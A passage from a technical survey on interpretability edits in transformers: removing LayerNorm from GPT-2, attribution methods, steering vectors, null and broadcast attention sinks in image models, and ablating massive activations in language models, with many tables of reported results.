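A constant divisor works best when all tokens have vectors of similar length, so the training loss also included a penalty for differences in σ between tokens. Removing LayerNorm took 300 training steps for the smallest model, and 800 steps and 26 GPU-hours for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

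As a control, they fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with its LayerNorms in place. The table gives the loss on held-out OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 0.025 |

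A loss increase of 0.025 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 2.5% less probability. Fine-tuning for longer didn't close the gap. All the models were originally trained with LayerNorm, so the experiment shows that a trained GPT-2 can work without it, but doesn't show whether GPT-2 could have been trained without it from the start.

GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm also failed badly on a few unusual texts. On the Pile, a more varied dataset, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three texts out of 10,000 caused nearly all of the increase. They contained tokens or sequences, such as tabs in computer code, that never occurred in the fine-tuning data. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01.

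LayerNorm's division normally limits the length of the vector that the readout receives, and therefore the size of the logits. Without it, an extreme activation can produce extreme logits. The same should apply to edits. At the final readout of the original model, an edit of length 400 has little more effect on its target than one of length 200. In the model without LayerNorm, the longer edit has twice the effect of the shorter one. Edits to this model also don't shrink the activation's existing content, but there is no limit on the effect of a badly chosen edit.

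### One exact calculation and one that did not improve

*Direct logit attribution* estimates how much a head contributes to a logit by multiplying the head's output by the readout weights, using the LayerNorm divisor from the unedited run. To get the true direct effect, a researcher has to subtract the head's output from the final residual stream and normalize again with the new divisor.

In the original GPT-2 small, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. It was 58% in the fine-tuned control and zero in the model without LayerNorm. Algebra guarantees the zero, because a constant divisor doesn't change when a head is removed. The 49% is more informative because it measures how far the final rescaling can distort a head's apparent importance. But subtracting a head's whole output is zero-ablation, which tends to change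 the divisor most, so the gap would probably be smaller with mean-substitution.

*Attribution patching* is a linear estimate of what activation patching would do. Swapping activations one at a time is slow in a large model, so the method estimates every swap from derivatives:

effect ≈ ∇f · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

Here f is the output of interest, such as the difference between two names' logits, and ∇f is its gradient with respect to the activation a. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover all the components.

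LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of this method's errors. Suppose a patch replaces the activation (100, 0) with (0, 100). After division by the length, the true result changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The derivative at the starting point is zero along the existing vector, so the linear estimate is (1, 1), which adds the new component but does not remove the old one. With a constant divisor of 100, the linear estimate would be exact.

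Baroni and colleagues tested the idea on 480 prompts like the "Mary and John" sentence in the previous section. They patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small, where attribution patching performs especially badly. Removing LayerNorm didn't help. The average improvement per layer over the fine-tuned control was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the estimates were if anything slightly worse.

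The remaining errors must come from other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in attention and the feed-forward networks. An edit in an early layer passes through many of these before it reaches the output, so even without normalization, a researcher has to run the edit to find out what it does. The test covers one small model and one task, and it measures how predictable an edit is, not how selective. But it is direct evidence against LayerNorm being the main obstacle to predicting edits.

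### Confidence neurons and the first token

Some neurons depend on LayerNorm's division. *Confidence neurons*, in GPT-2's last feed-forward network, have large output weights but shift all the logits by about the same amount. A uniform shift doesn't change the softmax output. But these neurons also lengthen the residual stream, so the final normalization shrinks everything else in it, which moves the logits closer together and makes the model's prediction less certain. Adding a vector at right angles has the same effect, but here the trained model uses it.

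Baroni and colleagues applied mean-substitution to the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium. The loss rose in the original model and didn't change in the model without LayerNorm. Few experiments come this close to testing normalization by itself, since this one makes the same edit to the same neurons with and without LayerNorm's division. The effect was also weaker in the fine-tuned control than in the original, so fine-tuning explains part of the drop, but the effect disappeared completely only in the model without LayerNorm.

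The models without LayerNorm are overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the inactive confidence neurons are only part of the reason. Removing LayerNorm makes a model easier to analyze in one respect, but it also removes a mechanism for expressing uncertainty.

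In GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between roughly 300 and 500. Yet the share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, so most attention sinks survived without an unusually long vector.

### A steering vector that normalization limited

In the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the position of a single normalization seems to determine how well a steering vector works. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, 2026) trained one steering vector per layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They added each vector to its layer's output and kept the model's weights fixed. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

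| Steered layer | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with random sampling (%) | 35.5 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 38.2 |
| Accuracy when always choosing the likeliest token (%) | 37.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 40.8 |

Without steering, the model scored 14.3% with sampling and 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token. The vectors for layers 23 and 24 helped, but much less than those for neighboring layers.

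To find the cause, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at several points between the end of layer 24 and the feed-forward network of layer 25. A vector inserted just after layer 25's input normalization did about as well as the layer 25 vector. They concluded that this normalization limits the effect of a vector that passes through it.

The experiment shows where the problem occurs but not why. The residual stream's norm may be so large at this point that a trained vector remains small by comparison, or the learned gain may suppress the useful directions. Moving the vector past the normalization also means that it enters only the attention calculation and is no longer part of the residual stream. Each position also had its own trained vector, so the experiment does not compare the same edit in two places.

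This is also not a general weakness of steering before a normalization. The layer 22 vector did well even though its effects passed through the same normalization after two more layers had transformed them. Llama 3.1 8B showed no similar drop in neighboring layers. The gap in Qwen was also much smaller when the model always chose the most likely token.

### Edits that restore the original length

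A common precaution is to shrink the edited activation back to its original length. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, do this in a method called MAT-Steer. If h is the original activation and x is the edited one, the last step is

x′ = x · |h|/|x|

This keeps the total length but doesn't preserve the old content. In the earlier example, |h| = 100 and the edit has length 200, at right angles to h. Their sum has length 224, so the method multiplies it by 0.447. The activation again has length 100, but only 45 of the 100 units of old content remain, alongside 89 units of the edit.

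In a model like GPT-2 or Llama, the next normalization gives exactly the same result with or without this step, because its output doesn't depend on the activation's length. *Angular Steering* (2025) makes the related point that RMSNorm already makes any earlier edit effectively length-preserving.

The difference appears in later layers. Suppose these layers add the same 50 units of new content in every case, at right angles to everything else. The table shows the length of each part relative to the total at the final normalization.

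| | No edit | Edit added | Edit added, length restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old content | 89% | 44% | 40% |
| Edit | 0% | 87% | 80% |
| Content from later layers | 45% | 22% | 45% |

Restoring the length lets later layers contribute as much as they normally would, but it preserves the old content slightly less well than plain addition does.

On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.9% without steering, 59.9% with MAT-Steer but no length correction, and 61.9% with the full method. The correction helped a little, but these scores measure only the targeted behavior, so they can't show whether the edit became more selective.

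When an activation's length is fixed, some loss of its other content is unavoidable. If the target direction makes up a fraction s of the length, everything else makes up √(1 − s²), which is 0.8 when s = 0.6. Adding a vector and then restoring the length shrinks all the other content by the same factor. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that, when the vector's strength is set to reach a chosen s for each token, this procedure is identical to rotating the activation toward the target by the shortest path.

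*Selective Steering* rotates activations within a fixed plane, defined by the target feature's direction and one other, and leaves everything outside that plane unchanged. If an activation of length 100 has a component of length 30 in the plane, the component outside it, about 95 units long, keeps its full size even after normalization. But the target can never exceed 30 units, and the rotation can overwrite whatever the second direction represented.

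## Replacing the contents of attention sinks in image models

If most tokens in an image model put nearly all their attention on one token, that token's value vector determines what the attention head adds to them. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call the token a *null sink* if its value vector is close to zero, so that the head adds almost nothing. They call it a *broadcast sink* if its value vector has ordinary length, so that the head adds nearly the same vector to every token. Both produce a bright vertical stripe in the attention map, but setting the value vector to zero has little effect at a null sink and a large effect at a broadcast sink.

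### How small a null sink's value must be

A head could also add nothing by mixing ordinary values that cancel each other. Fesser and colleagues proved that this stops working as attention becomes concentrated. Suppose a token s receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then

|vₛ| ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

The other tokens share at most ε of the attention, so together they contribute a vector of length at most εV. The sink's contribution is the output minus that vector, so its length is at most δ + εV. Dividing by the sink's attention weight gives the bound on the length of its value vector.

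If 10% of the attention goes elsewhere, the output's length is at most 0.05 and the longest value has length 5, then the sink's value has length at most (0.05 + 0.5)/0.9, or 0.61, which is less than an eighth of the longest. This bound falls to 0.10 with 1% of the attention elsewhere and rises to 5.1 with 50%. A bound of 5.1 is uninformative because no value in the head is that long. A researcher therefore has to measure the value at a weak sink, because the attention map and a small output don't imply that it is close to zero.

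To see whether training produces null sinks, Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head on sequences of 32 tokens, each with 64 random numbers. The head had to leave some tokens unchanged by adding nothing to them, and turn the rest into zeros by cancelling them. The first token was the same for every input and didn't count toward the error, so the head could use it as a sink.

Tokens that had to stay unchanged put 99.29% of their attention on the first token, the attention sink, while other tokens put 1.22% there. The sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. The researchers then either edited this vector while keeping the attention weights fixed, or removed the attention to the sink and scaled up the remaining weights to sum to one. The last two columns give the typical change per coordinate.

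| Edit | Task error | Change in tokens that should stay the same | Change in the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Use an ordinary value from another input | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Remove attention to the sink | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

The swap with another input's sink value had to be harmless, because the first token is the same for every input. The swap with an ordinary value is more informative. That value has length 7.872, so its typical coordinate is 7.872/√64 = 0.984, and 99.29% of that is 0.977, almost exactly the measured change. So attention to a null sink normally carries nothing, but any value a researcher puts there reaches every token that attends to it.

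### Why a broadcast update has rank close to one

Suppose the sink's value vector is (3, 4) and three tokens give it 90%, 95% and 99% of their attention. The sink then contributes (2.70, 3.60), (2.85, 3.80) and (2.97, 3.96) to their updates. All three are multiples of the same vector, so a matrix with these contributions as its rows has rank one. Each token gives at most a fraction ε = 0.1 of its attention to the other tokens, so they change its update by no more than ε times the length of the longest value vector.

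*Stable rank* measures how close a matrix is to this pattern. A matrix's singular values measure its size along independent directions, and its stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. Singular values of 10, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 105/100 = 1.05, while ten equal singular values give 10.

A low stable rank describes only what the head adds to the tokens. If the head adds exactly the same vector to every token, the differences between tokens stay the same, so a broadcast sink doesn't necessarily make the patches more alike.

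Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model on a task that required broadcasting. The source was whichever token pointed furthest along a fixed direction, so its position varied. Every token had to add a rotated copy of the source. The source received 93% of the attention in the first layer and 97% in the second. The table shows the task error after edits to one layer at a time.

| Edit | First layer | Second layer |
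|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set another token's value to zero | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| Remove attention to the source | 0.589 | 2.269 |
| Set the source's value to zero | 4.365 | 3.073 |

The large errors show that the model depends on the source, but not that the source's value carries the vector to be copied. Fesser and colleagues point out that zeroing can also destroy other information that later steps use. So they replaced the source's value in the second layer with its value from a different input. Every token's output moved toward the answer for that other input, and the error measured against that answer fell from 1.914 to 0.230, which shows that the value carried the vector.

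### Finding the two kinds in DINOv2

Fesser and colleagues applied two measurements to every sink they detected in the giant DINOv2 model. The *value-norm ratio* divides the length of the sink's value by the length of ordinary values in the same head, and the stable rank describes the head's update. The sinks fell into two groups:

- Null sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, had values less than 0.2 times the ordinary length.
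- Broadcast sinks, mostly in the deeper layers, had values of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank of about one.

OpenAI's large CLIP model also had both null and broadcast sinks. In the giant DINOv2 model with registers, the registers received most of the attention that had gone to patch and class-token sinks. Most register sinks were null sinks, and a smaller group were broadcast sinks.

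Sinks occur in particular heads. In the large DINOv2 model, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighboring heads never had one. Each head computes its own value vector from a token, so the same token could in principle be a null sink in one head and a broadcast sink in another.

Which token serves as the sink depends on the layer and the model. In the large and giant DINOv2 models and a large OpenCLIP model, the class token received the most attention in early layers and patches received the most in later ones. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, a research blog post, reports that in a base-sized CLIP model, patches receive more attention than the class token only in the middle layers. SigLIP, a similar model with no class token, has its sinks in the same four corner patches for every image. A researcher therefore has to locate the sinks separately in each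 model.

The number of sinks depends on the definition. In models they trained themselves, Fesser and colleagues counted a token as a sink when at least 90% of tokens put at least half of their attention on it. They called a sink null if its value-norm ratio was at most 0.2 and broadcast if it was at least 0.5, and left the rest unclassified. Their standard model had 0.25 null sinks and 0.09 broadcast sinks per image. Requiring every token to put at least half of its attention on the sink reduced both figures to 0.02. At that threshold, the bound on a null sink's value is nearly useless, so the classification depends on the measured values.

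### Swapping sink values

Fesser and colleagues tested whether the two groups do different things by editing the detected sinks in pretrained image models and measuring how much the final patch vectors changed.

| Edit | Null sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little change | Much less than with an ordinary value |
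| Use a sink value from another image | Little change | Much less than with an ordinary value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to it | Large change | Large change |

Zeroing a null sink's value changes little because the value was already close to zero. Replacing it with the average sink value or a sink value from another image also changes little, because those values are close to zero too. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value sends that value to every token that attends to the sink, as in the small model. Removing attention to the sink has a similar effect, because the attention moves to tokens with ordinary values.

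Zeroing the value at a broadcast sink removes the vector that the head was adding to all the tokens, but the sink value from another image is a good substitute. In the small broadcasting model, by contrast, swapping the source between inputs changed every token's output, because the value described one particular input. In the pretrained models, the shared vector seems to be largely the same for every image. Fesser and colleagues acknowledge that these sinks may work more like a learned constant than a channel for information about the image.

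As with the registers, an experiment that tested only zeros as the replacement would therefore exaggerate how much the model depends on the sink's information about a particular image.

### Changed patches and changed behavior

A change in the final patch vectors doesn't by itself show a change in behavior, such as a classifier choosing another category or a segmentation program drawing different regions. A classifier that uses only the class token might not be affected at all, and even one that averages the patches might be insensitive to the direction in which they moved.

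Blocking attention to sinks can change an image with little effect on how well it matches the prompt. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images from text by removing noise in many steps. At each step, Wu and Summa blocked attention to the token that received the most attention in each head of layer 12. Across 553 prompts, the score for how well the image matched the prompt changed by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to +0.0007), but the images changed about six times as much as when they blocked the same number of random tokens.

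Some of that factor of six must come from comparing against random tokens, which receive less attention than the most attended one. The sinks were also fairly weak, with about 9.5% of the attention in that layer, and most were text tokens. But the result shows that an edit can visibly change an image without making it a worse match for its prompt.

A large change to the activations can even improve a model's performance. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, replaced the sink patches in the last layers of a large CLIP model with ordinary patches from nearby. Given a caption, the model then ranked the matching photograph first 37.5% of the time, up from 35.3%. They attribute this to the class token being able to give more attention to informative patches.

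In the middle layers, an edit to a sink can also have little effect because another token replaces it. When Lu and colleagues blocked the strongest sink between layers 9 and 13, a different patch became a sink, and blocking that one produced another. The blog post *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* reports that zeroing two, four or eight of CLIP's patch sinks left its classification accuracy between 54.00% and 54.69%, compared with 54.19% before, and concludes that the sinks have no function. But other patches may have replaced them, so the test shows only that CLIP can classify images without those particular patches, not that it can do so without any sink. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, a similar model, needed a constant key and value to keep its accuracy, which suggests that it does need a sink.

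### Where the attention goes

Removing attention to a null sink is not always disruptive. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, in which a language model processes image tokens together with a question. They called an image token a sink if it lay outside the object the question was about and received at least 100 times an even share of the question's attention to the image.

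An image sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of the *text sink*, the text token that receives the most attention. Zhang and colleagues set the image sink key's component along that direction to the typical level for image tokens and left the sink's value unchanged. They tested this on questions about small details in photographs. In four models with strong image sinks and no limit on how far back a token can attend, the attention moved to the text sink, whose share rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. The models kept the same answer 94–99% of the time, and accuracy changed by at most three points.

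In the pretrained image models, by contrast, removing attention to a null sink changed the patches substantially. This is probably because Fesser and colleagues divided the attention among all the remaining tokens, most of which have ordinary values, whereas in the vision-language models most of it moved to another token that also passes on almost nothing. When Zhang and colleagues forced the attention onto the rest of the image instead, the output changed more, though accuracy again stayed the same.

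Gemma 4 is a partial exception. In most of its layers, tokens can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text and image, so the question's tokens can't attend to the text sink. Some image tokens become sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary length and dominate what those layers add. The same edit changed the 12-billion-parameter version's predictions far more than those of the other four models. Its answer stayed the same only 85% of the time, though accuracy fell only from 68% to 65%.

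This is weak evidence about the two kinds of sink, because the edit barely reduced the attention on Gemma's strongest image token. The method can also lower accuracy where sinks are rare. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, where image sinks hold only 12% of the attention to the image, accuracy fell from 68% to 61%.

### Choosing an edit

Before zeroing a sink, a researcher should determine which kind it is by finding the heads where it receives most of the attention, comparing its value there with those of ordinary tokens, and checking the stable rank of the update. If zeroing hurts performance, replacing the sink's value with one from another image tests whether the model depends on anything specific to the original image.

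The effect of an edit also depends on whether it changes only the sink's value or the whole token. Zeroing the value leaves the attention in that layer unchanged. Zeroing the token's residual stream also changes its key, and the resulting value may not be zero because of LayerNorm's offset. This may be why zeroing registers did so much damage even though most register sinks in the giant DINOv2 model are null.

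Reading out the class token or the average of the patches does little to reduce the effect of an edit to a broadcast sink. Suppose every token gives the sink 90% of its attention in the last layer, and the sink's value vector has a length of 5. Zeroing that vector moves every token by 4.5, so the class token and the average of the patches both move by 4.5 before the final normalization. Zeroing a value vector of the same length would move them by only 0.02 if its token received an even share of attention among 256 tokens.

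At a null sink, adding something is riskier than removing it. If a researcher steers the model by adding a vector to every token, the sink's value may no longer be close to zero, and the head would then add an unwanted vector wherever it used to add nothing. Fesser and colleagues didn't test steering, but their swaps with ordinary values show that attention to the sink can pass such a change to other tokens.

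A very long residual vector can protect a sink from this, but a null sink of ordinary length has no such protection. In the base-sized DINOv2 model that *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* examines, the corner sinks reach a length of about 452, while patches in the center have a length of about 15. If we add a vector of length 10 at right angles to each, then after normalization it makes up 2% of the sink's length and 56% of the center patch's, so the sink's value would normally change much less.

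## Changing massive activations in language models

In many language models, a few enormous values in the first token's vector make it far longer than any other token's. Setting four of these values to zero in Llama 2 7B destroys its ability to predict text, while setting them to their averages changes almost nothing.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as *massive* if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short sentence produces roughly 40,000 activations in each layer, of which at most four are massive. They always occur in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first period or line break.

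### From a massive activation to an attention sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these activations through Llama and Qwen models, which normalize before each part of a layer. In Llama 2 7B, the process has five steps:

1. *The first token turns toward a trigger direction.* It can attend only to itself, so the attention calculation applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This pushes its vector toward a particular direction s.
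2. *An early feed-forward network amplifies it.* The network in the second layer multiplies two projections of its input together, so for a few coordinates k its output is roughly λₖ(s · h)², where h is the normalized input and λₖ is very large. Doubling the input's component along s quadruples the output. These coordinates share the same s, so they all become massive together.
3. *The residual stream carries the result.* Later layers usually add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these coordinates, until a layer near the end cancels them.
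4. *Normalization makes the vector nearly constant.* Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 and all the others together have length 50. After normalization, that coordinate makes up 99.9% of the vector's length and the rest only 5%. Two such tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.998 even if the rest of their content is unrelated.
5. *The resulting keys attract attention.* Nearly constant vectors produce nearly constant keys. In some heads, the other tokens' queries match this key better than they match ordinary keys, and the token becomes a sink.

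In seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, but rarely elsewhere. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, so they can produce massive activations in the same way as the first token.

*Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) tested the role of direction by rotating token vectors. Rotating an ordinary token's vector toward that of the beginning-of-sequence token gave the ordinary token massive activations and made it an attention sink. Rotating the vectors of two sink tokens toward those of ordinary tokens removed both properties.

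Sinks can also form without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the normalization. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common sinks are. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
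|---|---|---|---|
| Before each part of a layer | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each part | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each part, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| None; a bounded function limits each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The activations shrank by a factor of 7 to 42, while the models predicted text just as well and kept their sinks. This agrees with the GPT-2 experiment, in which most sinks survived the removal of LayerNorm's division. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also questions whether massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that the two limit mixing between tokens in different ways. But a model trained with massive activations may still depend on them, even if it could have learned to work without them.

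### What deletion does to the rest of the vector

In the example from step 4, the first token's vector has length √(1,000² + 50²), or about 1,001. Setting the massive coordinate to zero leaves a vector of length 50. The next normalization rescales this vector to the standard length, which makes the other coordinates about 20 times as large as they would be without the edit. The table shows the effect of intermediate values.

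| Value of the massive coordinate | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other content, relative to the normalized length | 5% | 10% | 24% | 45% | 71% | 100% |
| Growth of the other content | 1× | 2× | 4.9× | 9× | 14× | 20× |
| Cosine similarity of two tokens with unrelated other content | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |

Halving a massive activation hardly changes the vector's direction, but reducing it from 100 to 0 changes the direction completely. The first token's key then differs from its usual one, so heads that used the token as a sink may attend elsewhere. Its value vector, which was nearly the same for every prompt, now depends on the rest of the token's activation vector.

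Setting the coordinate to its average has almost no such effect. If the average is 950, the other content grows by only 5%. This difference is realistic, because the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

### Zeros and averages in real models

Sun, Chen and colleagues made each edit once in 2024, in the layer where the massive activations first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

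| | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, perplexity | Llama 2 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to the average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

They concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases, constants that the model needs but that carry no information about the input. As a control, they zeroed the same number of median-sized activations, which did no harm. That control is weak because changing 0.2 to 0 barely changes the vector. Setting the massive activations to their average is the better control.

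Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. They calculated the averages on one collection of text and measured perplexity on others. These are some of their results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
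| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |

Setting massive activations to their average was harmless in all seven models, but setting them to zero did anywhere from negligible to catastrophic damage. The position of the normalization alone can't explain this range. The two Gemma 2 models normalize in the same places, yet zeros multiplied the smaller model's perplexity by 13 and raised the larger one's by only 11%. GPT-2 normalizes before each part of a layer, as Llama does, but zeros hardly affected it.

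Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail. They noticed a weak tendency for the damage to be worse in models where massive activations appear quickly, stay constant and disappear quickly. In Falcon 2 11B, massive activations instead grow in several steps, so later layers may rebuild much of what a single edit deletes. Deleting them again after every layer would test this explanation.

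### A switch with a threshold

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, studied the input to the feed-forward network that creates the massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, one coordinate of that input, number 894, appears to act as a switch. It averages about 8.8 on the first token, and in one example every other coordinate was smaller than 2.

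In a test with random inputs, moving the largest value into coordinate 894 made the network output massive activations of up to about 400. Moving it into either of two other coordinates produced none.

Mao and colleagues dispute an assumption in the formula from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, that the feed-forward network's gating function passes its input through almost unchanged. Of the six models Mao and colleagues examined, only Llama 2 7B came close to meeting this assumption. They derived the same squared growth for large inputs without it, so the two accounts agree that massive activations come from an early feed-forward network.

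Mao and colleagues then ran ten ordinary sentences through Llama 3.2 1B. They overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token with different values, changed nothing else, and measured the average share of attention that the first token received in the next layer.

| Value of coordinate 894 | Share of attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| 8.8 (unedited average) | 0.89 |
| −2.5 or higher | about 0.89 |
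| −7.5 or lower | about 0.46 |

Lowering the coordinate by 17 cuts the attention share almost in half, but lowering it by 5 or 10 produces no visible change, so a researcher who tried only those smaller edits might conclude that the coordinate doesn't matter. Zero-ablation would miss the effect because zero is on the flat part of the curve. Attribution patching would also miss it because the slope at the starting value is close to zero.

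Extrapolating from the steep part of the curve causes the opposite error and overstates the drop at larger edits. The share falls by 0.43 between −2.5 and −7.5, and extending that line to −25 would predict an impossible share of about −1. Tests at a few sizes are useful only if they include the size of the intended edit.

Normalization probably helps make the curve flat. As the earlier table shows, halving a massive coordinate can have little effect on the token's direction. Making it larger also does little. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but its sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 33.8%.

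The first token would receive some attention even without a sink, because it can attend only to itself and the next few tokens have few alternatives. In a ten-token sentence, spreading attention evenly would give the first token an average share of 0.29, so a share of 0.46 doesn't mean that half of the original sink survived. Mao and colleagues measured this curve in one layer of one model and didn't report how the edit affected the model's predictions.

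### Weakening the first token

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, tested whether partly weakening the first token could improve a model. They argue that this token's nearly constant vector makes attention too rigid. Their method, WeMask, takes the first token's input to attention and sets the coordinates with the largest learned RMSNorm gains to zero. For general knowledge and reasoning tasks, they applied it in every layer after the massive activations appear.

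The table shows the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks. In the first row, the mask was active only after fine-tuning. In the second, it was also active during fine-tuning.

| Share of coordinates set to zero | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask added afterwards | 64.43 | 64.91 | 64.88 | 64.74 | 64.63 | 37.89 |
| Mask active during fine-tuning | 64.43 | 64.92 | 64.73 | 64.76 | 64.88 | 62.24 |

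Performance again stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, with no harm from masking 70% of the coordinates but a 26.5-point loss from masking all of them. Fine-tuning with the full mask recovered most of the loss, so the model depends on the first token largely because its other weights have adapted to it.

Shi and colleagues conclude that moderately weakening massive activations helps and removing them completely hurts, but their evidence for the harm is much stronger. The largest gain without further training was 0.48 points, and the same method slightly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores on all five benchmarks they tried. The full mask is also a zero-ablation, since it sets the first token's key and value to zero. Replacing them with their averages instead would show how much of the damage comes from the zeros.

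Which coordinates were masked mattered more than how many. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 86.7% without a mask and 87.5% with WeMask. Masking the same number of random coordinates lowered the score to 57.5%, and masking the largest activations lowered it to 29.1%, close to chance. WeMask therefore probably spares most of the massive activations, even though Shi and colleagues describe it as suppressing dominant dimensions.

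The method was meant to make attention more flexible, but it also changed how often one model refused requests and how well another solved math problems. For math and safety tasks, Shi and colleagues applied the mask in only one layer. When they masked every coordinate, a safety-tuned version's score on XSTest, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, rose from 66.2 to 79.8. A math-tuned version's score on a set of competition problems fell from 43.0 to 38.3.

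### Massive activations and adversarial attacks

Massive activations might also make a network less sensitive to small disturbances. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, explain this with a simple network whose neurons switch on when w · x + b is positive. The distance from an activation x to the switching point is

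distance = |w · x + b| / |w|

Suppose a neuron has weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and bias b = 0, and its input is x = (1, −0.7). The input is 0.04 away from the neuron's switching point, so a tiny change could switch the neuron off. If the first coordinate is 100 instead of 1, the distance is 59.4. A large coordinate can therefore keep many neurons far from their switching points, and the network then responds almost linearly to small changes.

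Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the four or six largest activations in three transformers, or the same number of randomly chosen ones. They measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under an adversarial attack, the number of switching points near each input, and accuracy.

| Model | Edit | Accuracy | Unchanged under attack | Nearby switching points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
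| | Largest 4 zeroed | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | Random 4 zeroed | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | Largest 4 zeroed | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | Random 4 zeroed | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | Largest 6 zeroed | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 zeroed | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

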